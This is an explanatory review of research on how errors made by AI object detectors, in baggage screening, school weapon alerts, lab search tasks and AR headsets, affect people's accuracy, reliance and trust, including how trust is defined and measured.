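# Human performance and human trust when an AI object detector makes errors

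## Object detectors that help people, and the claim about trust

An object detector is a computer program that finds certain kinds of objects in an image and marks where they are. Some detectors send their output directly to a machine, such as a self-driving car. Others help a person, who looks at the marked image and decides, for example, how many fish there are or whether to open a scanned bag. The detector's mistakes can change both how well the person does the job and how much the person trusts the program, and these two changes may not match.

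*Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert, 2024) bases its experiment on a counting task. In a similar task, a person has to count the fish in a photograph of an aquarium after a detector has drawn red rectangles on it. The photograph shows ten fish, some half hidden behind others. Eight of the detector's twelve rectangles enclose fish, four enclose rocks or reflections, and two fish have no rectangle. A hurried person might count the rectangles and answer twelve, a wary one might ignore them and count the fish from scratch, and most people would probably do something in between. The task is a convenient example because the right answer is a single number, so it is easy to see how far off a person is.

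### What a detector puts on the screen

The rectangle is a bounding box. When it fits properly, its four edges touch the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points of the object. With each box, a detector normally outputs a class (fish, pistol, tumour) and a confidence value, a number that ranks the box against the detector's other candidates. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten detectors for baggage images, which also aim to give the class and location of each item. To train a detector, people draw boxes by hand on a large set of images, and training adjusts the detector until its boxes closely match theirs. Hand-drawn boxes on other images then serve as the answer key for testing the detector.

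Somebody also has to choose the minimum confidence at which the detector shows a box. At a low cut-off, it boxes nearly every fish but also many rocks, and raising the cut-off removes the rocks along with some of the fish. The mix of errors a user sees therefore depends partly on this setting. Some newer systems have no such setting. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) tested general-purpose models, which handle text as well as images, as detectors of surgical instruments, and scored their boxes without confidence values.

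### Who works from the marks

Airport security is the clearest case of a person working with a detector. An X-ray machine produces an image of the bag, and a human screener decides whether it shows a prohibited item (CASRA, 2023). Cani and colleagues note that people still do most of this inspection, and that the work is monotonous, stressful and prone to error when screeners tire. Software that marks prohibited items for screeners is only now receiving official approval. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which tests security equipment, publishes a list of approved systems. The first entry dates from January 2026, and by late July the list held products from two developers (ECAC, 2026).

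One of the two, from Smiths Detection, is approved for "alarm-only" screening, according to Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. Screeners then look only at the bags that the software flags, so they have no chance to catch an item in a bag it fails to flag, as they could if they looked at every image.

The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) sets the US rules for software that points clinicians to suspicious parts of an image, such as a possible nodule on a chest X-ray or a possible cavity in a tooth. The rule describes this software as an aid to the radiologist's own review, not a replacement for it. Surveillance staff use detectors to spot weapons in camera footage, and search teams use them to look for missing people in drone images of large areas. In all of these jobs, people have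 more imagery than they can examine closely, and the detector's marks guide where they look.

### Three kinds of error

A false alarm, or false positive, is a mark where there is no object of interest, such as the rectangle around a rock. In *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, Adeniji (2026) looks at a medical example, in which the detector may box a white blood cell in a blood smear as if it were a parasite.

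The harm a false alarm does depends heavily on the people who receive it. On 20 October 2025, software from the company Omnilert, which searches school camera footage for guns, raised an alert about a student who had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. According to the timeline that Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published, safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06 p.m., two minutes after it came in. The principal did not notice the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, and the local news outlet The Banner reported that police drew their guns on the student. The state's inspector general for education found that a user who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation message.

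A missed target, or false negative, is an object of interest that the detector leaves unmarked, like the two fish without rectangles. A false alarm draws the user's eye to the detector's mistake, but the user can find a missed target only by searching the unmarked part of the image. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged miss. An injured student says that the system failed to identify the gunman's pistol before a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, though no court has established this.

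A localisation error occurs when the detector finds a real object but marks its position inaccurately, for example by drawing a rectangle over a fish's tail and a patch of water. The user can usually tell which fish the rectangle belongs to.

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, divides errors more finely, into six types. Besides the three above, it separates out boxes with the wrong class, boxes with both the wrong class and a bad position, and duplicates, where two boxes land on one object. For someone who counts boxes, a duplicate does the same harm as a false alarm, since it adds one to the total. A wrong class may do no harm if the job is to count every creature in the tank. Bolya and colleagues give two other examples of how the importance of an error depends on the task. A doctor can correct the position of a box around a tumour by hand, so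 it matters most that the detector reports the tumour. A robot that has to grasp an object may fumble it if the box is slightly off.

### How researchers score a detector

To score a box for position, researchers compare it with the true box, the one a person drew for the answer key. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

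$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area shared by the drawn and the true box}}{\text{area covered by the two together}}$$

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for a perfect match. If a box of the right size shifts sideways by a fraction *s* of its width, its IoU becomes (1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*). A shift of one seventh of the width already lowers it to 0.75, and a shift of one third lowers it to 0.5. A box with an IoU of 0.5 can therefore cover two thirds of the true box, though most people would see that it is out of place.

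Scoring then needs a cut-off, above which a box counts as correct. Common choices are 0.5 and the stricter 0.75. De Witte (2023), in a master's thesis with the same title as the article, remarks that the right value depends on how much location matters for the use. Bolya and colleagues use 0.5 and add a lower limit of 0.1. They count a box of the right class that falls between the two limits as a localisation error, and a box below 0.1 for every real object as a false alarm on the background.

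With the cut-off in place, the rest is counting. Write TP for the number of correct boxes (true positives), FP for boxes that match no object, and FN for objects that no box matches. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that it marks. The aquarium photograph has 10 fish, and the detector draws 8 correct boxes and 4 extra ones. Precision is therefore 8/12, or about 0.67, and recall is 8/10, or 0.8. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.73.

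*TargetFinder* (2026), a paper on detecting buttons and menus on computer screens, points out that the harmonic mean prevents a detector from getting a good F1 score when only one of precision and recall is high. Suppose a detector covers the photograph with 100 boxes and so catches all ten fish. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not work for object detectors because it requires counting the places where the detector rightly drew nothing. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) explains that nobody labels the regions that contain no object, so there is no clear count to use.

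Precision also depends on how rare the objects are. In SIXray, a public collection of about a million baggage X-rays, only 0.85% of the images contain a prohibited item, according to Cani and colleagues. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 bags and, at that rate, 85 of them contain one prohibited item each. It marks 80 of those items, but it also puts one false mark on each of 5% of the harmless bags, which makes 496 false alarms. Recall is high, at 0.94, but precision is only 80/576, or 0.14, so about six of every seven marks the screener checks are false alarms.

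The Maryland schools had a similar experience. Matthews reports that the monitoring service filtered out 96% of what Omnilert's software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school district required a call to the police. The last figure gives an idea of what a person receiving the alerts sees on an ordinary day, though it is not quite a precision, because some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look.

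None of these scores includes the user, and the aquarium photograph shows how much that can matter. If two of the eight good boxes shift sideways by more than a third of their width, each counts as a false positive under the 0.5 rule, and the fish it belongs to counts as missed. Precision drops to 0.5, recall to 0.6 and F1 to 0.55, but the photograph still has twelve boxes, so a person who counts boxes still answers twelve. If the two boxes instead stay in place and two of the four false alarms are removed, there are ten boxes for ten fish. The person then gets the right answer because the two remaining false alarms offset the two missed fish.

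### The claim about trust

The detector's accuracy, which is how well its marks match the real objects, has to be kept separate from its effect on the person. Task performance is how accurately and quickly the person does the job with the detector's help. The obvious comparison is the unaided baseline, which is how well people do the same task without the detector. Trust is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far a person's answers follow the system's output. Trust and reliance often go together, but a screener with a long queue may follow marks she doesn't trust much because she has no time to do otherwise.

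Under the American rule for medical software, the FDA requires both a description of how the device performs by itself and results showing that clinicians read images better with it, but it does not ask how clinicians feel about the device.

The claim about trust is that people can do worse when the detector errs and still trust it. "Worse" might mean worse than with an error-free detector or worse than with no detector at all, and the second would be more troubling. An example in the aquarium would be a person who answers twelve, never learns that the correct answer was ten, and reports that the rectangles helped a lot.

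If this happens often, user satisfaction doesn't show that a tool is useful. That would be a problem for hospitals and airports, because asking staff is the cheapest way to test a new system and sometimes one of the few available. Makers of baggage detectors advertise impressive abilities that outsiders have so far found hard to verify, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026). A buyer may well rely instead on the impressions of screeners who tried the product, and if the claim is right, those screeners could like it even while missing more prohibited items.

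Conversely, trust can collapse after conspicuous mistakes even though people still do better with the detector than without it, as happened with the fish-counters studied by de Witte and colleagues. A manager who relied on the staff's opinion would then switch off a tool that was helping them.

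## How detector errors change what people get right

Whether people do "worse" with an error-prone detector depends on the comparison, and researchers have used at least four.

### Worse than what?

Suppose a screener judges 80% of bags correctly on her own. She then gets a detector whose output is right for 85% of bags. When the output is right, she judges 99% of bags correctly, and when it is wrong, 60%. Overall she gets 93% right. (The numbers are invented.)

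She does 13 points better than her unaided baseline, 8 points better than the detector alone, and 6 points worse than she would with an error-free detector. But on the bags where the detector errs, she does 20 points worse than she would without it, assuming those bags are no harder than the rest. The detector can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which comparison is chosen.

An airport deciding whether to install the detector needs to know how well screeners do without it. A developer who wants to know how much a more accurate detector would help needs the comparison with a perfect one. The detector's score on its own matters when an airport is considering removing the person from part of the job, as alarm-only screening does. Screeners' accuracy on the bags where the detector errs shows how well they catch its mistakes.

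People using a detector don't always outperform the detector alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Vaccaro and colleagues that covers many experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but they often did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

The screener's 93% comes from a simple identity. Let *a* be the detector's accuracy, here the share of images for which its output is right. (Whole images, unlike the empty places within them, can be counted.) Let *R* be the person's accuracy when the detector is right, and *W* the person's accuracy when it is wrong. Then

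$$\text{overall accuracy} = a \times R + (1-a) \times W$$

If *U* is the unaided accuracy, the detector breaks even when the overall accuracy equals *U*, which happens at

$$a^{*} = \frac{U - W}{R - W} = \frac{0.80 - 0.60}{0.99 - 0.60} \approx 0.51$$

With these numbers, a detector helps even if it is right only slightly more than half the time. Correct output raises the screener's performance from 80% to 99%, and wrong output lowers it by about the same amount, to 60%.

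The identity always holds, but *R* and *W* can change when the detector changes. If people check a better detector less carefully, *W* falls as *a* rises, and overall accuracy may not reveal the drop. Suppose *a* goes from 0.80 to 0.90 and *W* drops from 0.60 to 0.40. Overall accuracy still rises, from 91% to 93%, because the detector errors that people now handle badly are rarer.

*U* and *W* should also come from equally difficult images. A real detector may well fail on the same images that people find hard, such as those showing a knife edge-on. A low *W* then partly reflects the difficulty of the images, not only the detector's influence.

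### Looking for a T among Ls

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, avoided the problem of difficulty by simulating the detector. The team, from the US government research centre Sandia National Laboratories, ran five experiments with the same search task. Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background. Most were L-like shapes with an off-centre crossbar, and in 60% of the images one was a T with a centred crossbar. The team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them two dollars. Each participant judged 120 images by clicking "target present" or "target absent", and never learned whether their answers were right.

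In Experiment 1 people did this without help. In the other four experiments, a blue box appeared around the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers placed every box themselves, so they could set how often the "model" erred and put the errors on images that were no harder than the others. They told participants that the boxes might not always be right.

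The model could miss a T, box an L in an image without a T, or box an L while leaving a T elsewhere in the image unmarked.

After excluding people who failed attention checks or scored below 60%, the team analysed data from 37 people in Experiment 1 and 208 in Experiment 2, which had six groups. Experiment 3 had 587 people in 18 groups, and Experiments 4 and 5 had 303 and 300 people in nine groups each. Most groups had 28 to 36 people.

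Without boxes, people judged 80% of the images correctly. They found about 74% of the Ts and took around five seconds per image.

Experiment 2 varied the model's accuracy from 50% to 95%, with equal numbers of the three kinds of error. The table compares people's accuracy with that of an imaginary participant who answers "present" whenever there is a box and "absent" otherwise. The imaginary participant's scores are calculated from the number of errors of each kind and do not appear in the article. They are higher than the model's accuracy because "present" is still the right answer when the model puts the box on an L in an image that also contains a T.

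| Model's accuracy | People's accuracy with the boxes | Score from simply obeying the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% |
| 60% | 88% | 73% |
| 70% | 91% | 80% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

The unaided group judged 80% of the images correctly, and every aided group did better, even the one whose boxes were wrong half the time. That group judged 98.8% of the images correctly when the model was right. By the identity, it must have judged about 75% correctly when the model was wrong, only about 5 points below the unaided group. At those rates, the model needs to be right only about 21% of the time for people to break even. People also answered faster with more accurate models.

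With the 50% model, people scored 20 points higher than they would have by following its boxes without looking at the letters. With the 95% model, they scored about the same as they would have by just following the boxes.

People found 66% of the Ts that the 70% model missed, 67% of those that the 80% model missed and 52% of those that the 90% model missed. All three figures are below the 74% that people found without a detector, so when the detector missed a T, people did worse with it than without it.

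False alarms were much easier to handle, since people only had to look at the letter in the box. They correctly rejected 94% of false alarms with the 70% model, 97% with the 80% model and 89% with the 90% model. Accuracy was still significantly lower with the 95% model than with the 50% model.

These percentages come from few images per person. The 90% model missed a T outright in only four of 120 images and the 95% model in only two, so one mistake changes a person's score by 25 or 50 percentage points. I would not read much into the gap between 66% and 67%, or even 89% and 94%, but the drop in people's accuracy when the model missed a target is large and appeared again in every later experiment.

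### When the model only misses

In Experiment 3 the team varied the mix of errors. Three groups worked with a model whose only errors were missed Ts. They found 48% of the missed Ts when the model was 70% accurate, 43% at 80% and 37% at 90%. This decline was not statistically significant, but people did significantly worse on misses than on any other kind of error. Groups whose model made only false alarms rejected 78%, 74% and 64% of them at the same accuracy levels.

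However, overall accuracy in the misses-only groups rose from 83% to 86% to 92%. The 70% model missed 36 Ts and the 90% model missed 12, so people with the better model saw far fewer of the images they handled badly. A manager who saw only the overall figure would wrongly conclude that the better model had improved everything.

The mix of errors also affected how well people corrected the model. With a 90% model whose errors were two-thirds false alarms, people rejected 89% of the false alarms and found 44% of the Ts the model missed. When only a third of the errors were false alarms, they rejected 50% and found 26%. The difference was statistically significant only for the false alarms.

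In three other groups, every error was a box on an L in an image that had a T elsewhere. Anyone who followed the boxes would have scored 100%, because every image with a box contained a T. People scored between 87% and 94%. Some of them presumably noticed that the box was wrong, couldn't find the real T and answered "absent". People can therefore score higher on a yes-or-no question by accepting a box on the wrong object. Similarly, someone who counts boxes in the aquarium can get the right total even when some boxes are on the wrong fish.

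### What instructions changed

Experiments 4 and 5 reused the 70%, 80% and 90% models from Experiment 2 and added one more screen of instructions, which told people which images mattered most in Experiment 4 and warned them about the model's errors in Experiment 5. The table gives the share of Ts missed by the model that people found.

| Added instruction | 70% model | 80% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
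| All images matter (Experiment 4) | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a T matter most (Experiment 4) | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Images without a T matter most (Experiment 4) | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Watch for any model error (Experiment 5) | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Watch for false alarms (Experiment 5) | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| Watch for missed Ts (Experiment 5) | 30% | 31% | 32% |

The most effective instruction told people that images without a T mattered most, and did not mention missed Ts. People who received it seem to have spent more time on the images without a box, and so found more of the Ts that the model had missed. Telling people to watch for missed Ts made no significant difference within Experiment 5. A general warning about model errors helped with both misses and false alarms, compared with the plain request in Experiment 4 to classify all images correctly. But no instruction brought people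 near the 74% that the unaided group found.

### Different workers, different baselines

Comparisons between the five experiments need care because the participants differed. The team excluded more than a third of the people in Experiment 1 because they answered more or less at random, so for Experiment 2 it recruited only "masters", workers with a record of good results on Mechanical Turk. There were too few masters for the larger Experiments 3 to 5, so those were open to other workers again.

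Masters had found about half to two-thirds of the Ts the model missed. In Experiment 4, ordinary workers saw the same images and were reminded to classify everything correctly, but they found less than a third. The type of worker apparently mattered more than the model's accuracy.

The unaided baseline came from ordinary workers, so part of the rise from 80% to 87% in Experiment 2 may reflect better workers rather than the boxes. The exclusion rule may also have skewed the comparison. People who don't search will usually score below 60% without boxes and be excluded, but if they follow the boxes from a 70% model in Experiment 2, they score 80% and stay in the analysis. The later experiments may therefore include many people who don't search, while the baseline mostly excluded them. This would exaggerate how much the boxes harmed people's search for missed Ts.

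This objection applies less to Masters, since the team had to exclude only eight of them. Masters also fell short of 74%. Matzen and colleagues add that their participants had little reason to try hard. A screener who could lose her job for missing a pistol might search more carefully.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Overall accuracy is also a weak measure when targets are rare. If 0.85% of bags contain a prohibited item, as in the SIXray collection, a screener who clears every bag is right 99.15% of the time. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, addresses this by separately measuring how well people distinguish targets from non-targets and how readily they answer "present".

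It starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of images with a target for which the person answers "present", and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of images without one for which the person does so. (These are the person's false alarms, not the detector's.) Sensitivity, written *d′*, and the criterion, *c*, are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

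The function *z* converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. The person leans towards answering "absent" when *c* is positive and "present" when it is negative.

The averages of Matzen's unaided group allow a rough calculation, separate from the analysis in the article's supplement. People found 74% of the Ts and judged 80.2% of all images correctly, and 60% of the images had a T. They must then have answered "present" on about 10.5% of the images without one. That gives

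$$d' \approx 0.64 + 1.25 \approx 1.9, \qquad c \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.64 - 1.25) \approx 0.3$$

People could distinguish images with a T from images without one fairly well, but they tended to answer "absent". With the same sensitivity and no bias towards either answer, they would have found about 83% of the Ts but would also have reported a T in 17% of the images without one. So they missed some of the Ts because of caution rather than poor eyesight. These percentages are calculated from group averages, so they may differ from the average of the individual values.

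Sensitivity (*d′*) and response criterion (*c*) can change together. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, a larger search area lowered people's hit rate but left their false-alarm rate about the same, so *d′* fell and *c* rose.

Sensitivity can also reveal a benefit that a count of misses does not. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports an experiment in which about 600 people searched with an aid that was 33%, 67% or 83% accurate. People missed fewer targets as the aid improved, but their misses did not differ significantly from those of an unaided group at any of the three accuracy levels. Sensitivity differed significantly from the unaided group's only with the 83% aid.

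### Arrows that point to the wrong object

Researchers have also tested this problem with augmented-reality headsets, which add computer graphics to the wearer's view of a room, instead of flat screens. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) seated 56 students in front of 48 objects made of coloured toy blocks. For each search, the headset showed a picture of one object for five seconds, and the student then had to find it. Some searches were unaided. In others, the headset showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with its position, or an icon (a picture of the object that stayed in view).

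The help was always right for half of the students and wrong in two of every twelve searches for the other half. In those two searches, a look-alike had replaced the object in the room, so the right response was to report that the object was not there.

Without help, the students were right in 65% of searches. All three kinds of help raised accuracy, even in the versions that sometimes erred, but those versions raised it roughly 13 points less than perfect help did. The arrow saved the most time, while the icon made the students slower than with no help.

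Students were right 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. With the icon, the figures were 80% and 43%. (One sentence of the article implies 57% instead of 43%, but 43% fits better with the error rate given elsewhere in the article.) The identity gives an overall accuracy of about 76% with the arrow and 74% with the icon, even though students made far more mistakes with the arrow when the help was wrong. If the four percentages stayed the same, overall accuracy would be higher with the icon once the help was right less than about 77% of the time.

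Students who were given an arrow that was always right, and were told so, still scored only 92%. The instructions had also asked them to check each object against their memory of the picture, which sometimes led them to reject a correct answer.

### A real detector

Warden's team, like Matzen's, scripted the errors. Real errors may differ from scripted ones and from one system to the next. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), about 200 people per system reviewed pairs of faces that four commercial face-recognition systems had matched. The reviewers did about equally well on correct matches from all four. However, at the setting that let through more false matches, they accepted many more of one system's false matches than of the others'. Face matching is not object detection, but the result is a reason not to assume that one kind of simulated error can stand in for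 all.

In *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the block search with a working detector. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, researchers secretly play the part of the machine. The team trained YOLOv5, a fast and widely used detector, on 40,000 computer-generated images of the blocks. A camera on the headset fed the detector live video, and an arrow showed the wearer where it had located the target. The arrow could move to a better position as the wearer looked around.

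The experiment had 53 participants. For 25 of them the arrow followed the detector, which was right 88.9% of the time, and for the other 28 it always pointed to the right object. Everyone did 40 searches with the arrow and 40 without. Raikwar (2024), in *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience*, a doctoral dissertation, gives the results in detail:

| | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with arrow | Time unaided | Time with arrow |
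|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect arrow | 88.5% | 98.8% | 9.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Detector's arrow | 89.6% | 90.7% | 9.7 s | 8.3 s |

The perfect arrow made people much faster and more accurate. The detector's arrow saved them a little over a second, and its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. People were right about 90% of the time on their own, the detector was right 89% of the time, and people using the detector were right 91% of the time. In principle, they could have done much better by following the arrow only when it was right.

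When the detector's arrow was wrong, average accuracy fell to 33%. Counted search by search, people followed the wrong arrow in 88 of 112 cases. They gave these searches some thought, taking 16 seconds on average, compared with about 7 when the arrow was right. A wrong arrow therefore made people slower and less accurate than they were without the detector.

The dissertation gives an accuracy of 88.3% for searches with a correct arrow, which is too low to fit the overall accuracy of 90.7%. The 88.3% may be the share of all 1,000 searches that had a correct arrow and succeeded. If so, the 883 successes with a correct arrow and 24 with a wrong one would add up to 907, matching the overall figure, and people would have been right in more than 99% of searches with a correct arrow.

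Raikwar concludes that people were more inclined to follow wrong advice with the real detector than in Warden's scripted experiment. The accuracy figures suggest the opposite, since people were right 33% of the time with the detector's wrong arrows and 13% with the scripted ones. The tasks also differed, because Warden's students had to conclude that the object was missing, which may be harder than finding it elsewhere in the room.

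### Newer replications

Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, ran three further experiments, one on a desktop screen, one with an augmented-reality headset and one in virtual reality. In all three, people were faster and made fewer errors with help than without it, but they made more errors when the help was sometimes wrong than when it was perfect. The gap between searches with correct and incorrect help was largest in virtual reality, where people moved through a realistic scene. Warden, Dawkins and Johnson (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, report a similar pattern for wide outdoor-style scenes.

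The newer experiments gave less support to the 2023 finding that the most helpful cue also did the most damage when it was wrong. The most helpful arrangement in these experiments was a pair of cues, one for the general direction and one for the exact spot. In the desktop and headset experiments, the pair did no more damage than a single cue. A small difference appeared only when Warden pooled all three experiments.

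Warden attributes some of this uncertainty to the small number of searches in which the help could be wrong. The problem gets worse as detectors improve. With a detector that is right on 99% of images, a participant who sees 120 images will see about one error, so researchers need very long sessions or very many participants to learn how users cope with errors.

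## What trust means and how it is measured

A screener may accept every mark on her display because she trusts the detector, because she is tired or short of time, or because she reached the same answers herself. Researchers studying trust therefore have to ask people about it as well as observe their behavior, and the two methods often give different results.

### Lee and See's definition

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust, which is the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goal when the person is both uncertain and vulnerable. For example, a screener looking for prohibited items can't be sure what a cluttered bag contains, and she may be in trouble if the detector misses a knife. Trust would matter little if she could see at a glance whether every box the detector drew was right.

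Other writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. Lee and See distinguished these using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence. For example, the screener might believe that the detector is right about nine bags in ten, trust it in the sense of feeling comfortable depending on it, intend to give unmarked bags only a quick look, and then do so.

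Perceived accuracy is a belief, such as a baggage screener's estimate that the detector is right about nine bags in ten. A colleague could make the same estimate but trust the detector less because she suspects that the bags it gets wrong are usually the dangerous ones. Reliance is the behaviour that comes after belief and trust.

Self-confidence is also an attitude, but towards one's own ability. It matters because people often have to choose between the machine's judgement and their own. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews older experiments in which people used automation more when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and her own experiments found a similar relationship. A radiologist may therefore trust a detector a good deal and still overrule it because she trusts her own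 judgement more.

Liking is harder to separate from trust. Someone can like a detector's tidy display while doubting that its boxes are correct, and under Lee and See's definition only the doubt bears on trust. But they also regard trust as partly emotional, so some overlap with liking is probably unavoidable.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also have poor resolution, meaning that it changes little even when the machine's capability changes a lot. A detector could then get much worse while its users' trust ratings barely changed.

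### Two hard cases

The screener with a long queue follows marks she distrusts. Her trust is low but her reliance is high, so her answers would be a misleading measure of her trust. Lee and See mention the opposite case, in which operators trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust can affect behaviour only when people have a noticeable choice and take some risk by depending on the machine. The hurried screener takes a risk but has little choice. Patton suggests that people like her, who must depend on a system they distrust, can suffer extra stress and watch it more closely.

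Suppose another screener trusts the detector but checks every box because the airport's rules require it. Her answers may agree with the detector almost every time, but an eye tracker would record frequent checking, which researchers often take as a sign of distrust. If she finds a box around a hairdryer and clears the bag, she has shown only that she can recognise a hairdryer. How much she checked after the airport dropped the rule would be better evidence of her trust.

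In both cases the workplace largely dictates what people do, and a researcher would learn more about trust by asking them.

### Questionnaires

Patton cites a review by Kohn and colleagues that found more than 30 ways of measuring trust. In most questionnaires, people rate statements about the system from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers average the ratings. The statements vary widely between questionnaires.

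Madsen and Gregor's scale divides trust into perceived reliability, technical competence and understandability, as well as faith and personal attachment. Personal attachment is close to liking, so a high score on the full scale may partly reflect a pleasant interface. According to Patton, the most cited trust scale is the one Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It measures trust in a specific system and includes statements of distrust, for example that the system is deceptive.

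Gulati and colleagues developed a 12-item scale for trust in technology that covers risk, competence, benevolence and reciprocity. The risk items concern the possible harm from using the system, and the competence items concern how well it does its job. Benevolence is the belief that the system acts in the user's interest, and reciprocity is the expectation of getting something useful back from it. These last two make more sense for a voice assistant than for an object detector.

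When researchers report that errors left trust "unchanged", a scale that averages competence and benevolence ratings may have hidden a change. A person who notices crooked boxes might rate the detector as less competent but no less benevolent. Her average rating would then fall only slightly, and a small experiment could easily miss the change. A scale with only competence items would be more sensitive, but it would also be closer to a measure of perceived accuracy.

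Different trust scales do not necessarily measure the same thing. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) statistically tested which answers vary together and found two separate constructs behind the trust scales they examined. Two experiments can therefore reach different conclusions about "trust" simply because they used different questionnaires.

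### Estimates of accuracy

Researchers can also ask people how often they think the detector is right. Unlike a trust rating, this estimate can be compared with the detector's actual accuracy.

Matzen and colleagues asked participants to estimate the model's accuracy at the end of their letter-search experiments. In Experiment 2, each participant chose from a list of estimates from 20% to 100% in steps of ten. Of the 208 participants, 68 estimated correctly, 42 guessed too high and 98 guessed too low. These counts are a little rough because about a sixth of the participants used the 95% model and the list had no 95% option, but far more people underrated the model than overrated it.

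Among those who used the 50% model, the estimates went with large differences in performance:

| Estimate of the 50% model | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 98.8% | 67.0% |
| Correct | 98.8% | 85.0% |
| Too low | 98.8% | 78.5% |

The model was wrong on half of the images. People who overestimated its accuracy judged about 83% of all images correctly, compared with 92% for people who estimated it correctly. The difference came mostly from Ts that the model had left unmarked. Matzen and colleagues conclude that people who overestimated the model relied on it too heavily and did not search the rest of the image.

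However, people's searching may also have influenced how good they thought the model was. Someone who hardly searches will find few of the Ts the model missed, and may reasonably conclude that the model is good. Because people gave their estimates only at the end, the experiment can't separate these explanations. The comparison was also exploratory and divided only about 35 people into three groups.

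Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked for estimates repeatedly in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In Experiment 1, participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk (107 people) checked the output of a simulated face detector in three rounds of 30 images. The detector handled 80% of the images correctly in every round. About half of its errors were boxes on things that were not faces, and the rest were faces without a box.

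The study varied both what participants did about the errors and what they were told would happen to their feedback. Some only reported whether the detector was right or wrong on each image, while others also deleted bad boxes and drew missing ones. Some were falsely told that the detector would learn from their feedback between rounds, while the others were told that their answers would go to the researchers for quality control.

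After each round, participants estimated the detector's accuracy without counting. Their estimates were significantly lower after the third round than after the first, even though the detector had not changed, but the effect was small. Participants missing errors is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of them. The researchers suggest that the errors were so plainly wrong that seeing more of them made people increasingly negative.

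The article's introduction and results section report different findings on trust. According to the introduction, people who corrected boxes trusted the detector less than those who only reported errors, and thought it significantly less accurate. In the results section, neither the type of feedback nor the story about learning had a significant effect on trust, and the difference in perceived accuracy was not significant either. The people who corrected boxes did say that the detector had changed more for the worse. An earlier experiment by the same team, which supplied part of the data, had found lower trust.

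Participants in Experiment 1 rated only three trust statements, adapted from Madsen and Gregor: whether the system performed reliably, whether its output was as good as a highly competent person's, and whether it was easy to follow. They rated them once, at the end, so the ratings cannot show whether trust fell from round to round along with the estimates.

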